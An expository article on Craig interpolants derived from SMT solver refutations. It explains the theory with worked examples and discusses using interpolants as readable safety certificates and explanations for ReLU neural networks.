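# Craig interpolants as safety certificates for learned components

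## What are an interpolant, an SMT solver and a safety certificate?

If two logical formulas, A and B, cannot both be true, a Craig interpolant for them is a third formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only the symbols A and B share. The idea comes from the mathematical logic of the 1950s. Since 2003 it has also been a practical tool in verification, the field that uses programs called solvers to prove that a chip or a piece of software can never do some particular bad thing. Engineers now put neural networks and learned controllers into such systems, which raises the question of whether interpolants can serve as evidence that a learned component is safe, in a form that a small program can check and a person can read.

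### Safety as a formula with no solution

A solver needs an exact definition of "safe". The usual definition uses a region R of inputs and a set U of unsafe outputs, and requires that no input in R gives an output in U. For a network that advises pilots, R might contain every situation in which another aircraft is close and approaching fast, and U might contain the advice to maintain the current flight path.

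Testing cannot establish this, because R normally contains infinitely many inputs. Instead, we write a single formula which states that x lies in R, that y is the network's output on x, and that y lies in U. The part of the formula that represents the network is called the encoding. Any solution of the formula gives an input x that breaks the property. If there is no solution, the property holds for every input in R.

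Many networks allow such an encoding because they consist of very simple pieces. The commonest piece is the ReLU neuron (short for rectified linear unit), which adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get a number z and then outputs max(z, 0). It has two phases: active, when z > 0 and the output is z, and inactive, when z ≤ 0 and the output is 0. Within either phase the arithmetic is linear. Consider a toy controller with one input x between 0 and 2 and a single neuron that outputs y = max(x − 1, 0), and suppose that any output of 2 or more is unsafe. The formula is

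0 ≤ x ≤ 2, and z = x − 1, and ((z > 0 and y = z) or (z ≤ 0 and y = 0)), and y ≥ 2.

It has no solution, because y is at most 1 in the active phase and 0 in the inactive phase. Two cases are easy to check by hand, but each additional neuron can double the number of cases, so we use a solver.

### Satisfying assignments and refutations

A solver that finishes reports either that the formula has a solution or that it has none. If there is a solution, the solver returns a satisfying assignment, which gives each variable a value so that the formula is true. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Monniaux, 2016) gives the example (a or c) and (b or c) and (not a or not c), which is true when a and b are true and c is false. Anyone can check this by substituting the values. For a safety formula, the assignment is a counterexample, an input on which the component misbehaves.

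When a solver answers "no solution", there are no values to substitute and check, so the answer needs a proof, called a refutation. To build one, the solver first rewrites the problem as a set of clauses that must all hold. A clause is a list of statements joined by "or", each of them a true-or-false variable or its negation. The solver then needs only one rule, resolution, which derives "C or D" from "C or a" and "D or not a". The rule is sound because C must hold if a is false, and D must hold if a is true. If the problem has no solution, applying resolution enough times produces the empty clause, which cannot be true because it contains no statements.

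*Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2013) gives a short example of a refutation. The clauses are p, (not p or q), (not q or r) and (not r). The first two give q, the last two give (not q), and those two results give the empty clause. Real refutations are much longer. Monniaux points out that for some families of formulas, every resolution proof is exponentially long in the size of the formula.

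### The solver's loop

Resolution works on variables that are true or false, but the toy controller's formula contains inequalities between real numbers. Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, covers formulas that combine the two. *Efficient Generation of Craig Interpolants in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Cimatti, Griggio and Sebastiani, 2009) defines SMT(T) as the problem of deciding whether a formula without "for all" or "there is" can be satisfied with respect to a background theory T, which fixes the meaning of symbols such as + and ≤. For ReLU networks, the natural choice of T is linear arithmetic.

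Most SMT solvers combine two programs. A SAT solver handles the true-or-false structure and knows no arithmetic. A theory solver knows arithmetic, but handles only plain lists of constraints with no "or" in them. Monniaux's example shows them at work on three conditions:

(x ≥ 0 or 2x + y ≥ 1), and y ≥ 0, and x + y ≤ −1.

The solver replaces each inequality with a letter, which gives (a or b) and c and d. The SAT solver first proposes a, c and d true and b false. The theory solver rejects this because x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 rule out x + y ≤ −1, and it returns the clause (not a or not c or not d). This clause is called a theory lemma. It follows from arithmetic and can't be derived by propositional logic alone. The SAT solver then proposes b, c and d true and a false. The theory solver rejects this too and returns a second lemma, because 2x + y ≥ 1 and x + y ≤ −1 together force y ≤ −3, which contradicts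 y ≥ 0. No proposal remains, so the formula has no solution. The solver refutes the toy controller's formula in the same way, using one lemma to rule out the active phase and another to rule out the inactive phase.

A refutation in SMT is therefore a resolution proof that derives the empty clause from theory lemmas and the problem's own clauses. Monniaux warns that a highly optimised solver probably contains bugs, so it is worth having a separate, much simpler program check the proof. That program is the checker, and the certificate is whatever object it needs to confirm the property.

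### Three conditions

Suppose a solver has refuted a set of constraints. Divide the constraints into two groups, A and B. The division is the cut, and the person who poses the problem is free to choose it. In the definition that Cimatti and colleagues use, an interpolant for A and B is a formula I such that

1. A implies I,
2. I and B cannot both hold,
3. every variable in I occurs in both A and B.

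The third condition does not apply to symbols of the background theory, so an interpolant in linear arithmetic may always contain + and ≤. Logic textbooks often start instead from a formula A that implies a conclusion C, and define an interpolant as a formula that A implies and that itself implies C. Setting B to "not C" converts one version into the other, and Rümmer (2026) calls the difference mostly superficial in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*.

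As a simple example, let A = (p and q) and B = (not q and r). The refutation is a single step that resolves q from A against "not q" from B. The interpolant is q, the only variable A and B share. It follows from A, contradicts B, and omits p and r, which play no part in the contradiction. It is also the only interpolant, up to logical equivalence. The other formulas that contain only q are equivalent to "not q", "true" or "false". A implies neither "not q" nor "false", and "true" does not contradict B.

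An implication usually has more than one interpolant. *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (ten Cate and Comer, 2025) gives an example in which the premise is that there is a cat and all cats are big and green, and the conclusion is that something big is a cat or a dog. The premise and conclusion share the words "cat" and "big". Two possible interpolants are "some cat is big" and "there is a cat, and every cat is big". The second implies the first, so it is the stronger interpolant.

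The same pair of numerical formulas can have interpolants of different forms. In another of Monniaux's examples, A allows the points with x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 4 together with those with x ≤ 4 and y ≤ 1, while B contains the points where x and y are both at least 3. The solvers SMTInterpol and MathSAT both returned "x ≤ 1 or y ≤ 1", although the single inequality x + y ≤ 5 is also an interpolant. They produced the "or" because their proofs had split A into its two halves, and an interpolant's form depends on the proof it is computed from.

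### From a theorem to a tool

Interpolants originated in mathematical logic, before their use in verification. The logician William Craig wrote *Three uses of the Herbrand-Gentzen theorem* (1957) to connect model theory, which studies the structures that make formulas true, with proof theory, which studies derivations. Craig's theorem guarantees that an interpolant exists whenever one formula of first-order logic implies another.

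Forty years later, Pudlák (1997) set out to prove, in *Lower bounds for resolution and cutting plane proofs and monotone computations*, that certain refutations must be exponentially long. According to Cimatti and colleagues, that work contained two procedures for extracting an interpolant from a finished proof, one for resolution and one for sets of linear inequalities.

*Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking* (McMillan, 2003) brought interpolants into engineering. Model checking asks whether a system that moves from state to state can ever reach a forbidden one. A SAT solver could already show that a circuit had no bad run of up to k steps, but this didn't rule out longer bad runs. McMillan put the starting condition and the first step into A, and the remaining steps and the forbidden condition into B. The shared variables are then exactly those that describe the circuit after one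 step. The interpolant covers every state the circuit can reach in one step, perhaps with some extra ones, and excludes every state from which the circuit could reach the forbidden condition in the remaining steps. Repeating this procedure can yield a proof for runs of any length. Extracting the interpolant takes time proportional to the size of the refutation, so it adds little work once the proof exists. On twenty properties taken from a Sun microprocessor design, standard symbolic model checking finished none within 1,800 seconds, and the new method proved nineteen. McMillan received an award for the work in 2010 for having "dramatically changed the scale of systems that can be analyzed by model checking", as quoted in lecture slides from TU Graz (2026).

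Circuits can be described using only true and false, but programs also use numbers. To handle them, McMillan's *An Interpolating Theorem Prover* extended the method to linear inequalities and to functions about which the solver knows only that equal inputs give equal outputs. The 2005 journal version is the usual reference. By 2009, Cimatti and colleagues had built interpolation into MathSAT with only a minor slowdown in the solver's search.

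### Why anyone took an interpolant for a reason

A formula obtained from a proof need not explain anything, and the case that an interpolant does rests on the third condition. The philosophers Hintikka and Halonen argued in *Interpolation as Explanation* (1999) that an interpolant is a kind of explanation of why a conclusion follows, because it summarises how the situations described in the premise and the conclusion bear on each other. McMillan (2020), in *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences*, emphasises vocabulary, arguing that a fact about A can serve as an explanation for B only if it is stated in terms that B also contains, and that this restriction removes whatever in A is irrelevant to B.

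An example from Rümmer makes this fairly convincing. A short program computes Fibonacci numbers by keeping two running values, a and b, which start at 0 and 1. In each round, the new a is the old b, and the new b is the sum of the old a and b. The claim is that the program never returns a negative number. If we cut a two-round run after the first round, one possible interpolant is b ≥ 1. A programmer would give the same reason, since the next a will be the present b, which is positive. The loop counter and the temporary variable are also available at the cut, but neither appears in the interpolant. Rümmer remarks that interpolants taken from proofs contain only the variables that mattered to the solver's proof. Monniaux similarly compares a proof by hand, which would state what holds after each instruction, with a solver's raw refutation, which mixes variables from different moments of the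 run. Interpolation turns the refutation into the step-by-step kind of proof a person would write.

An interpolant that uses only shared variables can still be long. McMillan's 2003 paper describes the interpolants it obtained as typically highly redundant, with many subformulas that are written differently but equivalent. The 2020 paper accordingly lists simplicity as a separate requirement, since an interpolant over 500 shared variables could satisfy all three conditions without helping anyone understand the result.

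### Checkable and readable

AI safety researchers now also call for certificates of this general kind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) presents a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce the guarantee: a safety specification, a verifier, and a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings. It may be a proof certificate, but the definition also allows weaker guarantees, such as a bound on the probability of failure. For a single network in isolation, R and U serve as the specification, and the encoding is part of the world model.

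According to *Provably safe systems* (2023), people need to understand the specification and the program that verifies the proof, but not the proof itself. The verifying program may be only a few hundred lines long, and a powerful AI can find the proof. If that is right, a refutation of ten million lines is a good certificate, and an interpolant's readability is useful but not necessary.

A formula can also be easy to understand but too weak to serve as a safety certificate. McMillan's 2020 paper replaces the strict implications with probabilities, and its formulas describe units inside a network that recognises handwritten digits. For images the network classified as a 7, about three conditions on a layer of 4,732 units predicted that answer with 98 per cent precision. A person can understand three conditions, but a rule that fails one time in fifty cannot prove that a safety property holds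 for every input in a region.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) stresses that any certificate establishes the property somebody wrote down, but not that this property captures what safety requires. A person has to judge that, and a bare "proved" gives them very little to go on. A readable interpolant might tell them more. In the toy controller, where A contains the neuron and its input range and B contains the unsafe condition y ≥ 2, one interpolant is y ≤ 1. A checker would still have to confirm that A implies it, but an engineer who reads it learns that the output stays at least one unit below the limit, which the verdict alone does not show. The interpolant does not help the engineer judge whether 2 was the right limit.

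## How is an interpolant computed from a refutation?

After refuting the conjunction of A and B, a solver can compute an interpolant from the refutation without another search. It goes through the refutation from the starting clauses to the empty clause and attaches a formula to each clause. The formula attached to the empty clause is the interpolant, and the others are partial interpolants.

Cimatti and colleagues state the procedure for any background theory T and illustrate it with an example small enough to do by hand. A and B have three clauses each:

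A: (p or a1), a2, (not q or not a2)

B: (not b1 or b2), (not p or q), (p or b1)

Here p and q are true-or-false variables, and the other letters stand for inequalities:

- a1 is 0 ≤ x1 − 3x2 + 1
- a2 is 0 ≤ x1 + x2
- b1 is 0 ≤ x3 − 2x1 − 3
- b2 is 0 ≤ 1 − 2x3

A and B share the variables p, q and x1, so an interpolant may contain no others. The variable x2 occurs only in A, and x3 occurs only in B.

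### The arithmetic behind one lemma

The four inequalities cannot all hold, so the theory solver returns the lemma (not a1 or not a2 or not b1 or not b2). To see why they conflict, multiply a1 by 1, a2 by 3, b1 by 2 and b2 by 1, and add up the right-hand sides:

(x1 − 3x2 + 1) + 3(x1 + x2) + 2(x3 − 2x1 − 3) + (1 − 2x3) = −4.

If all four inequalities held, this sum would be at least 0, which gives 0 ≤ −4. The multipliers 1, 3, 2 and 1 are called Farkas coefficients. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a list of linear inequalities has no solution. *Farkas' Lemma and Motzkin's Transposition Theorem* (Bottesch, Haslbeck and Thiemann, 2025) contains a proof of the lemma that the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked.

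To get an interpolant, keep the same multipliers but add up only the inequalities from A. The two halves of the sum are then

- from A: 0 ≤ 4x1 + 1
- from B: 0 ≤ −4x1 − 5

and the first of these, 0 ≤ 4x1 + 1, is the Farkas interpolant for the conflict. It follows from a1 and a2, because adding non-negative multiples of true inequalities gives a true inequality. It contradicts b1 and b2, because adding it to B's half gives 0 ≤ −4. Rümmer explains why the third condition holds too. Every variable cancels in the full sum. If a variable is still present in A's half, B's half must contain it with the opposite coefficient, so the variable occurs in both A and B. In the example x2 has already disappeared from A's half, which works only because the multiplier of a2 is exactly three times that of a1.

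The solver does not need a separate search for the multipliers, because they are a by-product of the simplex method, which most solvers use for linear arithmetic. Cimatti and colleagues adapt a standard version of it. They give each left-over expression a name, here s1 = x1 − 3x2, s2 = x1 + x2, s3 = x3 − 2x1 and s4 = −2x3. The four inequalities then become plain bounds: s1 ≥ −1, s2 ≥ 0, s3 ≥ 3 and s4 ≥ −1. The simplex method rearranges the equations until one of them is incompatible with the bounds. In this case it arrives at

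s2 = −(1/3)s1 − (2/3)s3 − (1/3)s4.

The bounds on the right-hand side limit s2 to at most 1/3 − 2 + 1/3 = −4/3, but s2 must be at least 0. The coefficients in this row, together with 1 for s2, are the Farkas coefficients divided by three.

Encodings of ReLU networks also contain strict inequalities, since a neuron is active when z > 0. An older approach split 0 < t into "0 ≤ t and t is not 0", so the solver had to reason in a second theory and consider more cases. Cimatti and colleagues instead replace 0 < t with 0 ≤ t − ε, where ε is a positive number so small that its exact value never matters, and then add up the inequalities as before. If ε remains in A's half, the interpolant is a strict inequality.

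### From the lemma to the empty clause

The lemma is only one of the clauses in the refutation. To deal with the rest, we need three more terms. A literal is one entry in a clause, such as "not a2", and its atom is the same entry without the "not". The atom that a resolution step removes is the pivot. The procedure has four rules:

1. An input clause from A receives the "or" of those of its literals whose atoms occur in B. If there are none, it receives "false".
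2. An input clause from B receives "true".
3. A theory lemma receives an interpolant for the conflict behind it, with the constraints whose atoms do not occur in B on one side and all the others on the other side.
4. A clause obtained by resolution receives the partial interpolants of its two premises, joined by "or" if the pivot does not occur in B and by "and" if it does.

In the example, rule 1 assigns p to the clause (p or a1), "false" to a2, and "not q" to (not q or not a2). The three clauses of B receive "true", and the lemma receives 0 ≤ 4x1 + 1, written as J in the table.

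| Step | Premises | Pivot | Result | Partial interpolant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the lemma; (not b1 or b2) | b2, in B | (not a1 or not a2 or not b1) | J |
| 2 | step 1; (p or b1) | b1, in B | (p or not a1 or not a2) | J |
| 3 | step 2; (p or a1) | a1, not in B | (p or not a2) | p or J |
| 4 | step 3; a2 | a2, not in B | p | p or J |
| 5 | step 4; (not p or q) | p, in B | q | p or J |
| 6 | (not q or not a2); a2 | a2, not in B | not q | not q |
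| 7 | step 5; step 6 | q, in B | the empty clause | (p or J) and not q |

The interpolant is therefore (p or 0 ≤ 4x1 + 1) and not q. We can confirm this without the refutation. A contains a2, so its third clause forces "not q". Its first clause gives either p or a1, and a1 and a2 together give 0 ≤ 4x1 + 1, so A implies the interpolant. Now suppose that B and the interpolant both hold. Since q is false, B's second clause makes p false, so B's other clauses force b1 and then b2. Together, b1 and b2 require 4x1 ≤ −5, but the interpolant requires 4x1 ≥ −1 because p is false, so B and the interpolant cannot both hold.

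The same rules produce the interpolant y ≤ 1 for the toy controller, with the neuron and its input range in A and the unsafe condition y ≥ 2 in B. In the active phase, the A constraints x ≤ 2, z = x − 1 and y = z add up to y ≤ 1, which conflicts with y ≥ 2. In the inactive phase, the A constraint y = 0 gives y ≤ 0, which also conflicts with y ≥ 2. The atom that separates the phases, z > 0, does not occur in B, so the last resolution step joins the two bounds with "or". The result, "y ≤ 1 or y ≤ 0", simplifies to y ≤ 1.

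This is also why interpolants for larger networks can become long. If the whole network is in A, each combination of phases that the solver has to rule out separately can add an inequality to an "or". If the network is in B instead, and A only restricts the inputs, the phase atoms occur in B and the same splits produce an "and".

### Why the last formula is always an interpolant

The proof is by induction over the refutation. Take any clause C in it and divide its literals into two groups. Let C1 be the "or" of the literals whose atoms do not occur in B, and C2 the "or" of the others. The four rules ensure that C and its partial interpolant I always satisfy three statements:

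- A implies (I or C1).
- I and B together imply C2.
- Every variable in I occurs in both A and B.

The empty clause has no literals, so C1 and C2 are both false there. The three statements then become the three conditions in the definition of an interpolant.

We still need to check that each rule preserves the two statements. For an input clause from A, the partial interpolant is C2 itself, so the first statement is just that A implies C, and the second is trivial. For an input clause from B, the partial interpolant is "true", C1 is empty, and B implies C because C is one of its clauses. For a lemma, the interpolant J follows from the constraints that occur only in A, so either J holds or one of those constraints fails, which is the first statement. J also contradicts the remaining constraints, so if J holds, one of those fails, which is the second statement.

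In a resolution step on pivot p, let I1 and I2 be the partial interpolants of the two premises. If p does not occur in B, it appears only in the first statement. A then implies both "I1 or p or the rest" and "I2 or not p or the rest", and resolving these on p shows that A implies "I1 or I2 or the rest". A need not imply either I1 or I2 alone, but B's conclusion follows from B and whichever of them holds, so the rule uses "or". If p does occur in B, it appears only in the second statement. A then implies both "I1 or the rest" and "I2 or the rest", and therefore "(I1 and I2) or the rest". The rule uses "and" here because both are needed to resolve p away on the B side.

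Only the rule for lemmas involves arithmetic. The other rules treat a1 and b2 as propositional letters and depend only on where they occur. Cimatti and colleagues conclude that interpolating in SMT(T) reduces to interpolating T's lemmas. A developer who wants to support polynomial constraints, for example, has to replace the Farkas calculation but can keep everything else.

Extracting an interpolant takes little computation because each resolution step adds only one "and" or "or". Solvers reuse learned clauses many times, and Monniaux notes that some formulas have refutations with such reuse that are exponentially shorter than any refutation without it. An interpolant stored in memory can share its repeated parts in the same way, but it may be far longer when written out in full.

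### Many interpolants from one refutation

So far we have added up A's half of the sum, but we can also get an interpolant from B's half. We swap A and B, compute an interpolant for the swapped problem, and negate it. The swapped problem's interpolant follows from B and contradicts A, so its negation follows from A and contradicts B. Swapping doesn't change which variables are shared, so the negation is also an interpolant for the original problem, called the dual.

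For the lemma above, B's half is 0 ≤ −4x1 − 5, so the dual Farkas interpolant is 4x1 > −5. The ordinary one is 4x1 ≥ −1. In this small case, the ordinary interpolant is the strongest possible over x1 and the dual is the weakest, because every x1 ≥ −1/4 satisfies A's inequalities for some x2, and every x1 ≤ −5/4 satisfies B's for some x3. Both A and B rule out values of 4x1 between −5 and −1, and the width of that gap is the 4 in the contradiction 0 ≤ −4.

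Any threshold inside the gap, such as 4x1 ≥ −3, gives another interpolant. Alt's doctoral thesis develops this into a framework that can generate infinitely many interpolants of different strengths in linear arithmetic. The user chooses a factor between 0 and 1, and the result lies between the Farkas interpolant and its dual. In OpenSMT, an SMT solver from the University of Lugano (USI), this variant is called flexible Farkas.

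All of these are single inequalities. A conjunction can be stronger still, because adding inequalities together loses information. Cimatti and colleagues point out that the only reason to add A's inequalities is to get rid of variables that B does not contain, and that any further addition is unnecessary. They give a second example:

- A: 0 ≤ x1 − 3x2 + 1, and 0 ≤ x2 − x3/3, and 0 ≤ x4 − (3/2)x5 − 1
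- B: 0 ≤ 3x5 − x1, and 0 ≤ x3 − 2x4

The Farkas coefficients are 1, 3 and 2 for A, and 1 and 1 for B. Only x2 is missing from B. To remove it we have to combine the first two inequalities of A, but the third can stay as it is. The result is a decomposed Farkas interpolant. Asadi, Blicha and colleagues, in *Farkas-Based Tree Interpolation*, define it in general as a way of splitting A's Farkas coefficients into several non-negative lists, each of which eliminates the variables local to A by itself. Decomposition has a dual as well, which comes from leaving B's inequalities separate and negating their conjunction. This one refutation therefore gives at least the following interpolants, from strongest to weakest:

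| Variant | Interpolant |
|---|---|
| Decomposed Farkas | x1 − x3 ≥ −1 and 2x4 − 3x5 ≥ 2 |
| Farkas | x1 − x3 + 2x4 − 3x5 ≥ 1 |
| Flexible Farkas, for one choice of the factor | x1 − x3 + 2x4 − 3x5 ≥ 1/2 |
| Dual Farkas | x1 − x3 + 2x4 − 3x5 > 0 |
| Dual decomposed Farkas | x1 > 3x5 or 2x4 > x3 |

Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues state in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* that this order holds in general, provided every variant starts from the same A and B. Neighbouring variants are sometimes identical. In the first example, a1 and a2 both contain x2, so there is only one way to eliminate it, and the decomposed interpolant is the same as the Farkas one.

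The rules for resolution steps have a dual too. Rules 1, 2 and 4 are McMillan's. If we swap A and B and negate throughout, we get a second set: input clauses from A receive "false", input clauses from B receive the negation of whatever part of them A could mention, and a step uses "and" only when the pivot does not occur in A. Shared pivots, which give "and" under McMillan's rules, now give "or". If we apply the dual rules and the dual Farkas interpolant to the refutation in the first table, the result is

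(not p and 4x1 > −5) or (p and not q),

whereas McMillan's rules gave (p or 4x1 ≥ −1) and not q. The second formula implies the first but not the other way round. If p is false, q is true and x1 is 0, for example, only the dual holds. Kolárik and colleagues describe the general pattern: McMillan's rules typically give conjunctions, and their duals typically give weaker formulas that are disjunctions. The choice of rule for the lemmas is independent of the choice for the resolution steps, so a user can also mix them. McMillan's rules with the dual Farkas interpolant, for instance, give (p or 4x1 > −5) and not q.

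### Which strength is useful?

Every formula in this family proves the same safety property, so the choice among them doesn't affect the verdict, but it does affect what a reader can learn about the component. For the toy controller, the Farkas interpolant is y ≤ 1 and the dual is y < 2. The dual is just the negation of the unsafe condition y ≥ 2, so an engineer learns nothing from it beyond the verdict. In the five-variable example, the weakest interpolant is likewise just the negation of B. When the learned component is in A, I think the stronger variants are the natural default for a readable certificate, because they describe what the component does as well as what it avoids.

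Weak interpolants can also be useful. Asadi and colleagues discuss software upgrades, in which a programmer changes a function that a tool has already verified. Under suitable conditions, the tool only has to confirm that the new function stays within the old function's interpolant, which may be much less work than verifying the whole program again. A weaker interpolant accepts more replacements. For example, if somebody retrains the toy controller and its output can now reach 1.5, the new version violates y ≤ 1 but satisfies y < 2, and it is still safe.

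This reuse becomes harder when several functions change at once, because their interpolants must then jointly imply safety. Asadi and colleagues prove that ordinary Farkas interpolants from a single refutation always do, and that decomposed ones do if the solver chooses the decompositions carefully. There is no such guarantee for the flexible and dual variants, which include the weak interpolants that tolerate the most change in one component.

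The preference for stronger or weaker interpolants can also reverse when the formula is divided differently between A and B. Kolárik and colleagues put a single input in A and the network in B. A weaker interpolant then covers more inputs that receive the same class, which is what they want from an explanation.

### Solvers that produce interpolants

OpenSMT offers the widest choice of interpolation methods for linear arithmetic. According to USI's *LRA Interpolation*, a tutorial page for the solver, a single numbered option selects Farkas, dual Farkas, flexible Farkas or one of the two decomposing variants. Cimatti and colleagues implemented their procedures in MathSAT. SMTInterpol, from the University of Freiburg, handles linear arithmetic over rational numbers and integers, as well as the unspecified functions that McMillan's prover covered.

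The solver cvc5 computes interpolants without a refutation. It generates candidate formulas from a grammar, which the user can supply, and tests them until one meets the conditions. This gives the user direct control over the form of the result, but the search can become very slow if the simplest interpolant is large. Other procedures, which also need no proof, exchange satisfying assignments and small contradictory subsets between a solver for A and a solver for B.

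Such alternatives are worth having because the four rules assume a tidier refutation than most solvers produce. For example, the rules assume that every clause at the start of the proof belongs to A or to B. When solvers convert their input into clauses, they introduce new variables for parts of the formula. Cimatti and colleagues therefore require the solver to convert A and B separately, with different new variables for each, so that none of these variables is shared by accident.

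Simplification causes a similar problem. Suppose we cut the toy controller inside the neuron, with 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and z = x − 1 in A and everything else in B. The only shared variable is z, and we want a bound on it. If the solver first replaces z with x − 1 everywhere, it removes z from the problem and introduces x into B. This step is sensible in ordinary solving because it makes the problem smaller. For interpolation, the solver has to skip the substitution, restrict it to one side of the cut, or record how to undo it later.

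Each atom in a lemma must also be assigned to A or B. If an atom occurs in both, rule 3 assigns it to B, but other procedures let the implementation choose. Asadi and colleagues show that this choice can cause problems when a tool computes interpolants for several cuts from one refutation. In their example, an atom is assigned to different parts for different cuts, and the resulting interpolants don't fit together, even though each is correct individually. They avoid the problem by assigning each atom to one part and keeping that assignment for all the cuts.

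Some proof steps cannot be assigned to either A or B. Solvers for integer arithmetic may round the constant in an inequality derived from both, and Rümmer notes that such an inequality can contain variables found only in A alongside variables found only in B. His rules handle this case but need integer division in the interpolant. Networks with real-valued weights and inputs avoid this difficulty.

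Modern proof logs create a further obstacle because, as Monniaux mentions, a solver may record something more compact than a full resolution proof. In the most common formats, a SAT solver records only the clauses it learned, and the checker works out why each one is justified. To interpolate, a tool must first reconstruct the missing resolution steps. Some formats also let the solver add a clause that does not follow from the input, as long as adding it cannot make a satisfiable problem unsatisfiable. The induction above fails for such a clause because A and B need not imply it. Another program may therefore have to translate a valid proof that A and B conflict before it can be used for interpolation.

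Monniaux reported in 2016 that SMT-LIB, the common input language for SMT solvers, had no standard command for requesting an interpolant. Implementations have also contained serious errors. Christ, Hoenicke and Nutz (2012), who developed SMTInterpol, warned that the earlier interpolating tool CSIsat was unsound for linear integer arithmetic, so a formula it returned as an interpolant might not have been one.

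## What does an interpolant say about a neural network?

The toy controller has one input and one neuron, so its interpolants are all bounds on a single number. In a larger network, an interpolant can relate several inputs to each other, and the cut can fall between layers. A network with three inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show what a reader can learn from the resulting formulas, and how much they depend on which proof the solver finds.

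### From weights to a formula

After training, the weights of a ReLU neuron are fixed, so the sum z it computes is a linear expression in its inputs. If the weights were also unknown, the formula would contain products of variables, which linear arithmetic does not cover. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) proves that every ReLU network translates into linear real arithmetic in polynomial time. Each neuron gets a two-case formula like the one in the toy controller.

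SMT solvers also accept the two cases as an if-then-else term, y = ite(z > 0, z, 0), which sets y to z when z > 0 and to 0 otherwise. The variables for one layer's outputs reappear as the next layer's inputs. The same encoding works for convolutional networks, common in image recognition, because they amount to ordinary layers in which many weights are zero. Many classifiers end with a softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. Softmax is not linear, but it never changes which score is highest, so the encoding can omit it.

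Kolárik and colleagues illustrate their tutorial with a network whose three inputs each lie between 0 and 4:

- h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x3)
- h2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 − x3)

Class 1 gets the score h1 − 4h2 and class 2 gets −h1 + 4h2. The network chooses the class with the higher score, or class 1 if they tie, so it chooses class 1 exactly when h1 ≥ 4h2. For the input (1, 1, 3), h1 is 5 and h2 is 0, because −1 + 1 − 3 is negative. The scores are 5 and −5, so the network chooses class 1.

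The if-then-else term is not the only exact encoding. Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha (2025), in *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability*, compared two others, which replace the case distinction with an extra variable p that can only be 0 or 1. The leaner of the two needs upper and lower bounds on each neuron's z, which an optimiser computes beforehand. In the example, z2 = −x1 + x2 − x3 lies between −8 and 4, so the constraints for h2 are

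h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ z2, h2 ≤ 4p, and h2 ≤ z2 + 8(1 − p).

Setting p to 0 forces h2 = 0, and setting it to 1 forces h2 = z2. On small networks, this encoding took up to 18 per cent less time to build than the other encoding, but computing explanations afterwards took about as long with either. Although both encodings describe the same network, they give the solver different constraints to combine, so they can lead to different refutations and therefore different interpolants.

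### One input in A, the network in B

To ask why the network assigns (1, 1, 3) to class 1, put the input in A and everything else in B:

- A: x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 3
- B: the two neurons, the limits 0 and 4 on each input, and h1 < 4h2

The last constraint negates the property. With more than two classes, it would be an "or" that holds when at least one other class scores higher. A and B share only x1, x2 and x3, so h1 and h2 cannot appear in the interpolant.

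Any interpolant for this cut holds at (1, 1, 3), because A implies it. It also contradicts B, so no input within the limits can satisfy it and still get class 2. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) use the term "space explanation" for such a formula over a classifier's inputs, which guarantees a given class wherever it holds. For a safety property, A would contain a region instead of a single input, and the interpolant would cover that region and usually more.

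The solver has to rule out both phases of h2. In the inactive phase h2 is 0, so h1 < 4h2 requires a negative h1, which a ReLU neuron cannot output. This conflict uses only constraints from B, so its partial interpolant is "true" and the final interpolant comes entirely from the active phase, where z2 > 0 and h2 = z2. The solver can rule out the active phase in at least three ways.

The phase proof uses only the condition z2 > 0, which means −x1 + x2 − x3 > 0. This contradicts A, where the input has x1 − x2 + x3 = 3. A's part of the sum gives the Farkas interpolant x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 3. Negating B's part gives the dual, x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0, which is exactly the condition for h2 to be inactive.

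The score proof doesn't need z2 > 0. It combines h2 = z2 with the output constraint h1 < 4h2. In either phase of the first neuron, h1 is at least 2x1 + x3, so B requires

2x1 + x3 < 4(−x1 + x2 − x3), or equivalently 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 < 0.

At (1, 1, 3) the left-hand side is 6 − 4 + 15 = 17. The Farkas interpolant is therefore 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 17, and the dual is 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0.

The range proof also uses z2 > 0, but it takes the limit x2 ≤ 4 from B instead of the value x2 = 1 from A. Together, z2 > 0 and x2 ≤ 4 give x1 + x3 < 4, but the input has x1 + x3 = 4. There is no gap between these two conditions, so the Farkas interpolant and its dual are both x1 + x3 ≥ 4. Kolárik and colleagues give this formula as their example of a space explanation for class 1.

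The percentages in the table show how much of the input cube each formula covers.

| Proof | Farkas interpolant | Dual |
|---|---|---|
| Phase proof | x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 3 (32%) | x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0 (83%) |
| Score proof | 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 17 (39%) | 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0 (91%) |
| Range proof | x1 + x3 ≥ 4 (50%) | x1 + x3 ≥ 4 (50%) |

### One proof's reason

All of these formulas guarantee class 1, but for different reasons, and the stronger ones cannot all be ranked by strength. For example, neither x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 3 nor 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 17 implies the other, because the input (0, 0, 3) satisfies only the first and (4, 3, 1) satisfies only the second.

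The dual from the score proof is the exact class boundary. When h2 is active, the network chooses class 1 exactly when 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0. When h2 is inactive, the network always chooses class 1, and the inequality also holds because its left side equals 4(x1 − x2 + x3) + 2x1 + x3 and neither part is negative. The phase proof's dual leaves out some inputs of class 1. At (2, 4, 1), for instance, h2 is active, but the network still chooses class 1 because h1 = 5 exceeds 4h2 = 4.

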